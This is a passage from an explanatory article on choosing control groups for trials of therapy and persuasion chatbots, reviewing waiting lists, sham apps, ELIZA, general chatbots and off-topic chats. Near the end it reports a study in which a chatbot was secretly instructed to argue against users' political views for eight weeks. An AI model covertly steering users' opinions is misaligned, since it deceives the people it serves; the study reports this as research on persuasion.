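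After four weeks, 27.6% of those who thought they had received the intervention were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those who thought they were waiting. But Cunningham and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the groups did not differ significantly on the three planned outcomes. Waiting seemed to matter mainly to people who had already begun to change. Among them, those who thought they were waiting averaged 21.4 drinks a week at the end, compared with 14.5 for those who thought they had received the intervention. Less committed people averaged about 24 or 25 in either group. This fits the idea that a waiting list interrupts people's own efforts, though the interaction was only just significant. People may also have read the feedback more carefully when they believed it was the treatment.

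The effect may be different for chatbots. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* is a 2021 plan for a similar experiment with people seeking help online. It suggests that they may have higher hopes of a new treatment because they sought out the study themselves. It also notes that being told to wait may have less effect online.

A trial can reduce the problem by recruiting people who are all waiting for a different treatment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* studied patients on a waiting list for talking therapy in Britain's National Health Service, some of whom received the chatbot Wysa. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But the researchers lost contact with 30 of the 76 patients, and a trial with 46 people left could easily miss a difference of three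 points.

### Two trials of therapy chatbots

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed to provide therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group also received daily prompts to use the chatbot.

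The best-known result of the Therabot trial is a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) still quoted it more than a year later, along with reductions of 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages describe change within the Therabot group, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. If the waiting-list group also improved, Therabot's advantage over it must be smaller than 51%.

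In *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth News, 2025), Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the improvements were "comparable to what is reported for traditional outpatient therapy". The trial did not test this, because nobody in it was randomly assigned to a therapist. Patients in studies of outpatient therapy may have differed from the trial's participants in how ill they were or how likely they were to recover on their own.

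Because its control group was a waiting list, the trial can show how being offered Therabot and daily prompts compares with waiting. This comparison is useful because many people have no therapist to go to. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But the trial cannot show whether the benefit came from Therabot's therapeutic training or from daily attention, hope or any pleasant conversation. If waiting discouraged the control group, the benefit would also look larger than it was.

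Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 had fallen by 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and 2.17 points more than in group therapy. Depression fell by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but Kai made no difference to post-traumatic stress symptoms.

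*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives average scores that change how these differences can be interpreted. It appears to be a second report on the same trial, with 977 students.

| Anxiety score | Start | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
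| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list comes from students on the list getting worse. The effect still counts, because preventing a rise in anxiety is also a benefit. Pressures that affected everyone are a more likely cause of that rise than waiting, even though students on the list had to wait about six months for treatment, until after the final follow-up. Anxiety rose just as much among students in group therapy, who were not waiting, and The Jerusalem Post notes that the trial took place during prolonged security tensions. For depression, waiting remains a possible cause, since scores rose by about one point on the waiting list but fell slightly in group therapy.

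Group therapy would normally count as a strong control, but the rise in anxiety also makes it a weaker one in this trial. Anxiety outcomes were no better with group therapy than with waiting, so outperforming group therapy on that measure adds little evidence. The groups had about 20 members, and students might have done better in smaller groups or with individual therapy.

The two treatments took similar amounts of time. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 weekly 90-minute sessions, or about 77 minutes a week, and Shoshani and colleagues estimate that students using Kai spent 82 minutes a week with it. That estimate equals the average number of words they wrote each week divided by 20, so it appears to have been calculated from word counts rather than timed. But Kai was available at any hour, adapted to each student, and sent reminders and weekly summaries. Shoshani and colleagues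 acknowledge that these differences, rather than the therapeutic content, may explain part of the result.

The trial also does not isolate the effect of Kai's manner. Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more, but the researchers did not vary the bond, and students may have warmed to Kai because they were feeling better. Students' expectations could also explain the improvement, because they knew which treatment they had and reported all the outcomes themselves. An assistant with no connection to Kai's developer handled the random assignment, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. These precautions guard against bias in assignment and analysis, but they cannot ensure that students in different groups expected the same benefit.

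### Dividing an effect into parts

A trial with several control groups can show where a benefit comes from. Suppose researchers randomly assign people with a personal problem to four groups. Average distress falls by 2 points on a waiting list, 4 with a chatbot that talks about something else, 7 with a neutral chatbot that discusses the problem, and 8 with a warm one that discusses it. The standard deviation is 10 points.

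| Comparison | Difference | What may explain it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot and waiting list | 6 | Everything below | 44 |
| Off-topic chatbot and waiting list | 2 | Time, attention, hope, not having to wait | 393 |
| Neutral chatbot and off-topic chatbot | 3 | Discussing the problem, and any hope this adds | 175 |
| Warm chatbot and neutral chatbot | 1 | Warmth | 1,570 |

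The headline effect is 6 points, of which warmth accounts for 1. The three smaller differences always sum to 6, but treating them as the separate contributions of three ingredients assumes that no ingredient changes the effect of another. Warmth and the subject of the conversation may interact, as warmth and advice did in the earlier example. For instance, warmth might add 3 points in small talk if discussing the problem already makes people feel cared for. Testing this would require a fifth group, with a warm off-topic chatbot.

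Dividing the effect this way also assumes that waiting does no harm. If waiting reduced people's improvement by 1 point, they would have improved by 3 points without the promise of later treatment, and the chatbot's advantage over no treatment would be 5 points. The estimate for warmth would still be 1 point, because it doesn't depend on the waiting list.

The last column of the table shows why few trials isolate a single ingredient. It uses a more precise version of the 16/d² rule given earlier for the number of people needed in each group:

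n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The advantage that Baskin and colleagues found for therapies over poorly matched placebos, d = 0.465, requires about 73 people per group, but their figure for well-matched placebos, d = 0.149, requires about 707. Adjusting for people's scores at the start reduces these numbers, by about half if scores before and after treatment correlate at 0.7.

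A small trial with a good control can therefore easily miss a real effect. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much like the invented one. The researchers randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. The therapy chatbot's users had somewhat better results for depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not significant. With about 62 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about d = 0.5 or larger. The trial cannot show that a therapy chatbot is no better than ChatGPT, and the researchers call for a larger sample and longer treatment.

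### Choosing a control to suit the question

Mohr and colleagues divide controls into three classes, each suited to a different purpose. Untreated groups and waiting lists are useful for a first test of a new treatment. Usual care shows whether a treatment would improve on what a clinic already provides. Controls that researchers design to share some components with the treatment help explain how it works.

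Freedland and colleagues, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers first define the main purpose of the trial, then choose the control that best serves it, and only then consider practical and ethical barriers. If they cannot use that control, they can modify it or find another that serves the same purpose. If no suitable control exists, the panel advises them to reconsider the trial rather than run one that answers a different question.

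The panel argues that the right control depends on the stage of research, and that a tougher one does not always make a trial more rigorous. Early on, a control that is very hard to beat can end research on a promising treatment before its developers can improve it. Later, when health services decide whether to adopt the treatment, a control that is too easy to beat is the greater risk. By this standard, a waiting list was a defensible choice for an early trial such as Therabot's, but it would be a poor basis for recommending Therabot over other chatbots.

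The control should also receive as much care as the treatment. Mohr and colleagues point out that manuals for control therapies often list what therapists must not do without saying what they should do. Supervisors then check only that therapists avoid the forbidden techniques, and therapists may deliver the control with less skill and enthusiasm. A similar problem could arise with chatbots if developers spent months refining the warm version and then made a neutral one by adding "do not express sympathy" to its system prompt. The neutral version might do worse simply because it was a poorer chatbot.

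It is still unclear how often trials of language-model chatbots choose suitable controls. Druart and colleagues plan to review trials published since January 2023, including those with no control group. Two reviewers will independently record the type of control, the reasons given for it, and whether it suits the trial's aim and accounts for placebo effects. Druart and colleagues will also examine whether trials with certain controls report positive results more often. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

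*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 review of chatbot trials with students, covers 23 groups of studies, whose controls range from waiting lists and written information to other chatbots. Averaging these results together would mix answers to different questions. For this reason, *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, which compared 4,281 ways of doing a meta-analysis of psychotherapy, warns against lumping controls together.

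## How is a sham chatbot built, and how have shams performed?

Most experience with shams comes from health software other than chatbots, such as apps that treat insomnia and games that train attention. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials of such software for psychiatric and neurological conditions. It found 313 studies with a comparison group, 68 of which used a sham. All but one of these shams took as long to use as the treatment.

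### Four ways to disarm a program

The researchers in these studies disarmed the software in four ways.

| Method | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the active part with a neutral one | 48 (71%) | Neutral images instead of positive ones |
| Remove the active part | 6 (9%) | A timer instead of coping strategies for people with psychosis |
| Swap in an unrelated active part | 7 (10%) | A game for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that trains skills the disorder does not mainly affect |
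| Weaken the active part | 7 (10%) | Brain training at an easier level |

Neutral material keeps users occupied, but it may bore them. Removing the active part makes boredom more likely, and users may become suspicious of an app that shows them little more than a timer. An unrelated task can be as demanding as the real one, but it works as a control only if the skill it trains does not affect the outcome. A weakened program still contains some of the active ingredient, so the comparison measures the difference in effect between a larger dose and a smaller one.

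In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, Amo and Lieder (2025) used an unrelated task as the sham. InsightApp has two automated coaches that teach people to question anxious thoughts and accept anxious feelings. The placebo version replaced the coaches with exercises for executive functions (skills such as planning and self-control). Participants spent an average of 161 minutes on the study with the real app and 154 with the placebo. General mental health did not differ between the groups afterwards, but under stress, anxiety rose 15% less in the group that used the real app.

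Even with the time matched, the two versions differed in more than the coaching, because the researchers also asked the treatment group to use the app during the day whenever they noticed anxiety. Both groups started with a reflection exercise drawn from the same therapies as the coaching, which may have reduced the difference between them.

If a sham omits too much of a treatment, the treatment's benefit has several possible explanations. Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) discuss two insomnia programs whose shams had this problem in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*. The sham for SHUTi lacked both the core cognitive behavioural therapy and the suggested sleeping times, so either could have produced the benefit. The sham for Sleepio had no online community, although Sleepio's developers described the community mainly as a way to keep people engaged.

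A sham that keeps too much of the real chatbot may work as a treatment. Lutz and colleagues point out that regular use of an enjoyable app resembles behavioural activation, a therapy that encourages depressed people to become more active. Games can also distract people from a bad mood or give them a sense of mastery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that it is difficult to make a control that "appears to function like the investigational device but delivers no therapy".

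Researchers could check before a trial whether their sham has either problem. Bos and colleagues call a sham "validated" if it has been shown, or can reasonably be expected, to match the treatment in hope and engagement. None of the 68 studies used a validated sham, though a few cited earlier research in which the sham had shown no clinical benefit.

### When sham and treatment improve equally

Bos and colleagues could compare the progress of both groups in 32 trials. They counted a group as improved if its main outcome was significantly better at the end than at the start.

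| Treatment group | Sham group | Trials | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not improve | Did not improve | 2 | Was the trial large enough? One had 6 patients |
| Improved | Did not improve | 7 | Was the sham engaging enough? |
| Improved | Improved about as much | 10 | Did the sham contain an active ingredient, or did neither program work? |
| Improved more | Improved | 13 | Did the groups differ in hope or use? |

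Sham groups improved in 23 of the 32 trials. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in 30 blinded trials with 5,680 participants. Depression in the sham groups improved by an average of g = 0.44 from the start to the end of treatment. That figure includes natural recovery and regression toward the mean, so the effect of the shams is probably smaller.

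The ten ties are hard to interpret. Perhaps neither program did anything and people recovered on their own, or perhaps hope and attention helped both groups. The sham may have contained the treatment's active ingredient, or the treatment's advantage may have been too small for the trial to detect. The last explanation is plausible for a trial that compared brain training with the video game Tetris in only 18 people with ADHD.

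Adding an untreated group can narrow down the explanations when the treatment and sham groups both improve. In a trial by Teng and colleagues (2019), anxious people saw a threatening word and a neutral one on their phones, and then a letter in place of one of them. In the treatment, the letter always replaced the neutral word, to train attention away from threats. In the sham, it replaced either word at random. Both groups improved more than people on a waiting list, so natural recovery probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers suggested that both versions may have taught people to concentrate and ignore distractions. If so, the sham was a good control for testing the theory about threats, but it was not inert.

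How much people used each program also matters. When a treatment and a sham perform equally well, Bos and colleagues regard the result as good evidence against the treatment only if the sham was well built and no more engaging. In a trial of an app for problem drinkers, for example, people spent 31 minutes on the sham but 20 on the treatment, so the sham's greater appeal could have hidden a real benefit. A better result for the treatment is convincing only if the sham was at least as engaging. Readers can seldom check this, because only 11 of the 43 trials with results compared engagement or satisfaction between the groups.

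When a treatment and its sham performed equally well, most researchers blamed the sham, the sample or the way they had delivered the treatment, and few concluded that the treatment did not work. Some of these explanations may be right, but researchers who question a sham only when it does well will rarely discover that a treatment is ineffective. They could avoid this by stating before the trial what they would conclude from such a result.

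### A sham tested before use

Gallegos, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, tested a sham before using it in a trial. The FDA had asked for a sham version of KIOS, an app that gives people with opioid addiction personalised support alongside their medication. The sham had the same login, colours, buttons and emergency contacts, but gave users general facts about drugs instead, with true-or-false questions about them three times a week. The real app's reminders might suggest a slow, deep breath, while the sham's contained only a note that this was the reminder the user had set.

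Twenty-one people in stable outpatient treatment used the sham for four weeks, with no control group. The researchers set two criteria in advance: participants had to believe that the app was an active treatment, and their depression and quality of life must not improve.

The sham met both criteria. Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 believed they had used an active treatment. The average depression score went from 10.7 to 11.8 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27 where higher scores are worse. Quality of life did not change significantly either. Fifteen participants met the goal of logging in an average of three times a week, and overall satisfaction was 91%.

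The test of belief was fairly easy to pass because the researchers had told participants that they were evaluating an app with information about addiction, so nobody had reason to suspect a sham. People who know that half of a trial's participants will get a sham may be more suspicious. A sham should also give people as much hope as the treatment does. Participants accepted this app as a real treatment, but most said that it would not change their drug use.

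The study was also too small to show that the sham is inert. Its P value for depression (.50) implies a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 2 points to a worsening of about 4. A meta-analysis of 39 chatbot trials, cited in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026), found average benefits for depression and anxiety of g = 0.28 to 0.31. That is slightly less than 2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is about 6 points, as it seems to have been in this sample. The sham could therefore help as much as a typical chatbot without the study detecting it.

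A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but there would still have been no control group to compare with. The sham could have helped even though the average did not change, because these patients might otherwise have got worse. An inert sham would also have seemed effective, and failed the test, if they would have recovered anyway.

The second criterion is questionable. A good sham contains all the incidental factors of the treatment, so if hope and attention help people, its users should improve. Bos and colleagues suggest that the ideal may be a trial in which both groups improve but the treatment group improves more. If a sham's users don't improve at all, it may have failed to give them hope.

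### ELIZA as a comparison

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), the oldest chatbot, has served as a control. It imitates a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who listens with empathy and lets the client lead. The program looks for certain words in what the user types and uses simple rules to turn the user's statement into a question. For example, "I argue with my daughter" might become "Why do you argue with your daughter?" The reply can sound attentive even though the program can't understand the sentence. According to *Cloze* (2026), a paper about a research platform for chatbot conversations, Weizenbaum noted how easily ELIZA kept up an illusion of understanding.

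People may also confide in a program because they do not expect it to judge them. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to disclose things and express sadness when they believe they are talking to a computer rather than a human operator. ELIZA gives almost no advice, but it gets people to describe their problems, so it is an active treatment if self-disclosure helps.

Researchers have compared ELIZA with a later program, MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), which uses open questions to help people notice conflicts in their own thinking. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) summarises two trials in which students had one short conversation. In the first, with 48 students (Gaffney and colleagues, 2014), MYLO users found their program more helpful than ELIZA users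 found theirs and made more progress with their problem, but depression, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups. In the second, with 213 students (Bird and colleagues, 2018), MYLO users again found their program more helpful, but neither progress nor symptoms differed.

Bennion and colleagues then ran a similar trial with 112 people aged 51 to 90 who each had a distressing problem. They changed ELIZA's layout and input method to match MYLO's, so people would judge the conversation rather than the interface. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 10.

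| Average distress | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYLO | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| ELIZA | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The difference between MYLO and ELIZA was not significant straight after the conversation and only just significant two weeks later, at about d = 0.4. General symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress fell by similar amounts in both groups. The averages come from the 47 people in each group who provided complete results, out of 59 assigned to MYLO and 53 assigned to ELIZA.

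ELIZA's users rated its helpfulness at only 1.4 out of 10, yet their distress fell by almost 2 points. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that regression toward the mean or natural recovery may explain the improvement in both groups, since there was no untreated group for comparison. Although the interfaces matched, people spent an average of 24 minutes with MYLO and 15 with ELIZA. MYLO's small advantage may therefore come from longer conversations or a better impression of the program rather than from its therapeutic method.

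The ELIZA results are also a reason for caution about studies without a control group. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* mentions a case series in which users of a newer version of MYLO had a large reduction in distress. But distress fell among ELIZA's users too, by about one standard deviation.

### Therapy chatbots against general chatbots

A sham can also be an existing chatbot not designed for therapy. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with two control groups among 148 Chinese students who had depressive symptoms. One group used XiaoE, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in daily modules, for a week. A second group received an e-book about depression and a daily article. The third talked at least once a day to Xiaoai, a general chatbot made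 for small talk, about the topics XiaoE covered that day. On the self-esteem day, for instance, students were to ask Xiaoai for advice on improving their self-esteem.

| | XiaoE | E-book | Xiaoai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Change in PHQ-9 after one week | −2.4 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Change in PHQ-9 after one month | −2.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Dropouts by one month | 5 (10%) | 17 (35%) | 20 (40%) |

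XiaoE did significantly better than both controls at both times. After one week, its advantage was about 0.7 baseline standard deviations over Xiaoai and 0.3 over the e-book. Researchers using only Xiaoai as a control would have reported an effect more than twice as large as those using only the e-book.

Surprisingly, the chatbot was the weaker control, even though it resembles XiaoE more closely than a book does. Xiaoai may have discouraged students by giving poor answers to questions it was not designed for. Its users started with the highest depression scores, so regression toward the mean should have lowered their average, yet it did not fall in the first week. XiaoE also sent daily reminders and guided students through each task, so its advantage over Xiaoai includes any benefit of being a better product for this purpose, as well as the benefit of the therapy.

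Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. If the Xiaoai users who left had felt no benefit, the remaining users would look better than the original group, and XiaoE's advantage would be larger than it seems. If they left because they had recovered, the advantage would be smaller. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions about the missing scores. XiaoE's advantage over Xiaoai remained significant at both assessments, but its advantage over the e-book remained significant only at the one-week assessment.

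The trial by Kuta and colleagues used ChatGPT, a much more capable general chatbot. Of its 185 adults, the analysis included only the 147 who gave usable answers at the start: 44 in the group with the therapy chatbot, ChatMind, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the questionnaire group. The treatment lasted three weeks, with three sessions a week. Everyone was promised access to ChatMind afterwards, so the questionnaire group was in effect a waiting list.

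PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind than in the questionnaire group (d = 0.47), and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Both differences were significant, but those for anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression were not. The two chatbots differed by only d = 0.03 on the PHQ-9, in ChatMind's favour, and the confidence interval ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so either chatbot could be moderately better than the other.

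Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format, which may have put people off. The article gives conflicting figures for dropout. According to the text, between 60% and 65% of each group completed the final questionnaire, but a table lists dropout rates of 66% for ChatMind, 47% for ChatGPT and 44% for the questionnaire group. The researchers' statistical test for uneven dropout matches the table, so ChatMind may have lost far more people than the text suggests.

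### Why a modern general-purpose model makes a poor sham

Kuta and colleagues told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. A modern model can respond to this with sympathy, sensible questions and practical suggestions, and may help users reframe a distorted thought, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. ChatGPT was therefore a rival treatment rather than a sham. The tie doesn't show whether ChatMind's solution-focused method works, because ChatGPT may have helped people in similar ways.

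Birk and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence of the "nonspecific effects of digital engagement". They also cite a study in which curated collections of popular online content did almost as well as purpose-built programs, with a difference of less than d = 0.15. Incidental factors such as hope and structure could explain both findings, but so could real advice, which ChatGPT can give and which popular content for people seeking help probably contains. Neither comparison can separate the effect of that advice from the effect of using a plausible digital tool.

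"General chatbot" is too vague a description of a control. Students who talked to Xiaoai showed no improvement in depression in the first week, but adults who talked to ChatGPT did improve over three weeks. The trials also differed in participants and length, so the chatbots may not explain the whole difference. Still, researchers can infer little about how a current model would perform as a control from a chatbot that was a weak one in 2021.

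*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* makes a related criticism of a trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial's reference group could talk to the chatbot about anything, including personal matters, which made the control less distinct from the treatment. The paper recommends conversations on non-personal subjects as a better placebo, though changing the subject can alter more than the emotional content.

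### Building a sham step by step

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot based on a language model helps depressed people by teaching them to question harsh thoughts about themselves. They could build a sham in five steps.

1. Name the active ingredient. In this case, it is learning to compare a harsh thought with the evidence. Sympathy, attention and daily routine are incidental, so the sham has to keep them. If the chatbot also helps people plan enjoyable activities, the researchers must decide whether to keep that part in the sham or test both ingredients together. They should also write down what they would conclude from a tie.

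2. Freeze the interface and pacing. Both versions need the same name, appearance, reminders, session length and typical length of reply. Druart and colleagues note that even notifications and visual design may need to match. The underlying model should stay the same too. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT users who reached their free message limit were switched to a smaller model. Emergency help must remain in both versions, as it did in the KIOS sham, and researchers have to consider whether withholding the ingredient is acceptable at all.

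3. Remove the ingredient and fill the gap. Instead of asking for evidence against a harsh thought, the sham could ask for more detail about when it occurred and what the person was doing. This takes similar effort but teaches no questioning. Like a control therapy, the sham needs instructions for what to do as well as a list of forbidden techniques. Researchers should then read sample conversations, because a model that has learned to be helpful may start questioning the thoughts anyway.

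4. Pilot both versions for credibility and engagement. Participants should know that one version may be a sham. After the first session, researchers can ask how much people expect the chatbot to help, which is more informative than asking whether it seems real. They should also record time spent, messages sent and dropouts. With 50 people in each group, the confidence interval for a difference in expectancy extends about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so a pilot of that size can detect a serious mismatch but cannot rule out a modest one.

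5. Test for inertness. Researchers can compare the sham with no treatment and measure whether its users become better at questioning harsh thoughts. Mood alone is a poor test, because hope and attention may improve it even if the sham lacks the ingredient. An absence of significant improvement in the skill is not enough. The confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within a margin that the researchers chose beforehand as too small to matter.

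This last requirement is called an equivalence test. If the two groups truly do not differ, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m² ≈ 17.1 / m²

where m is the margin in standard deviations, 1.645 corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level and 1.282 to the 80% chance of passing. A margin of 0.4 requires about 107 people per group, and a margin of 0.15 about 760. The wider margin could be enough for the skill if the real chatbot improves it greatly. For mood, where a typical chatbot's whole benefit is about 0.3, even a sham with half that benefit would be a problem, so researchers would need the narrower one.

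Few teams could afford a separate study of that size. Bos and colleagues recommend that later trials compare the treatment with both a sham and an untreated or usual-care group. With an untreated group, the same trial could also show whether the sham changed the skill it was not supposed to affect.

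## Can a chat on another subject control for time and attention?

Researchers can control for time and attention with an off-topic chat, in which both groups talk to the same model for the same length of time and only the subject differs. For example, one group might discuss a conspiracy theory or a health problem while the control group discusses pets or hobbies. This kind of attention-matched control takes less work than a sham chatbot because nobody has to remove an ingredient from the software.

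When the control group chats about another subject, both groups experience the novelty of talking to a machine, make the effort of typing and receive replies. But the off-topic conversation is less relevant to people's concerns, usually involves less self-disclosure and gives them less reason to expect any benefit. The model may also behave differently, for instance by writing longer replies about a serious problem than about a pet.

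Like any substitute conversation, an off-topic chat can have effects of its own. A chat about cats is unlikely to change someone's view of the moon landings but may well improve their mood. The design therefore suits experiments on beliefs better than experiments on mood.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) provided an early model for this design in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the treatment group, the language model GPT-4 Turbo gave each person evidence against the reasons they had offered for their belief. The control group talked to it about an unrelated subject. The treatment reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

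The trial needed a control group partly because of how it selected participants. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, explains the procedure. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they find credible, a model condenses it into one statement, and they rate their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. The analysis includes only people who give a rating of 50 or more, so their second ratings will tend to be lower through regression toward the mean. The off-topic group passes the same threshold, so it should show the same fall.

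In one of the follow-up's two experiments, 336 people had the debunking conversation, 364 read a single tailored message from the model, and 203 had an off-topic chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the off-topic group to discuss the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions, so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary topic. This is sensible, although the medical system is not a neutral topic for someone whose theory concerns vaccines. With 58 to 75 people per topic, the trial could easily miss a difference between topics smaller than half a standard deviation.

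An off-topic control can show that a debunking conversation changes beliefs, but not which part of the conversation changes them. People might respond to the evidence, defer to a seemingly impartial machine, or relax because the machine is polite. Costello and colleagues changed these features one at a time in their other experiment, with 1,290 people. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or told the model to inform rather than persuade. It fell substantially only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

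These results suggest that evidence is the main cause of the effect, but the other features may also contribute. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed smaller reductions.

*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan, in *Science*) reports that problems with the 2024 article's public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce, and that the screening criteria were applied inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis. The original figures therefore need some caution, but other trials support the general finding. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is smaller than the effects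 of 0.79 and 1.15 in the two original experiments, but still large for one conversation.

### One open argument or eight weeks of hints

Velez and colleagues used both an off-topic chat and a chatbot without instructions to persuade as controls. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about their impressions of autumn.

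| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Control condition | Same chatbot without the instructions | Chat about autumn |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Autumn is a good subject because it has no obvious connection with basic income. But the off-topic design guarantees that the treatment group has a persuasive conversation, which seldom happens in ordinary use. Even though the researchers added two features partway through to encourage talk about the economy, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

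The larger figure is therefore relevant to how much a conversation persuades people once it takes place, and the smaller one to what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. To predict a real product's effect, researchers need the second kind of comparison, in which the control group uses the same product without the change and both groups choose what to talk about.

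Rarity explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

Some of the 0.36 may come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. An off-topic chat does little to hide the purpose of the persuasive one. Participants rated the open persuader 1.55 standard deviations higher than the autumn chatbot on whether it was trying to persuade them, and they answered the same questions about basic income immediately before and after the conversation.

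A control chat on the same subject can reduce this problem. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Both groups had thought about social media for a similar time, so the comparison separates the slant of the replies from the effect of thinking about the subject, which a control chat about autumn could not have done.

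### Personal advice compared with hobbies

Off-topic controls are harder to interpret when the outcome is well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight versions, the model discussed the person's health, career or relationships, and its advice varied in how cautious, concrete and personalised it was. In the ninth, the control, people discussed their hobbies or interests. This control was meant to separate the effect of discussing a personal problem from the effect of talking to a supportive machine. In an automated check, 98.5% of conversations kept to the assigned kind of subject.

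Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high because the model also gave advice about hobbies, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, although it was instructed only to keep to the subject. The control group therefore also received the treatment being tested, in a smaller amount.

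The advice also differed in how hard it was to follow. Trying a new board game takes less resolve than changing jobs, so the gap of 16 percentage points may understate the difference in the model's influence. The result still shows that people report acting on a chatbot's personal advice more often than on its casual suggestions.

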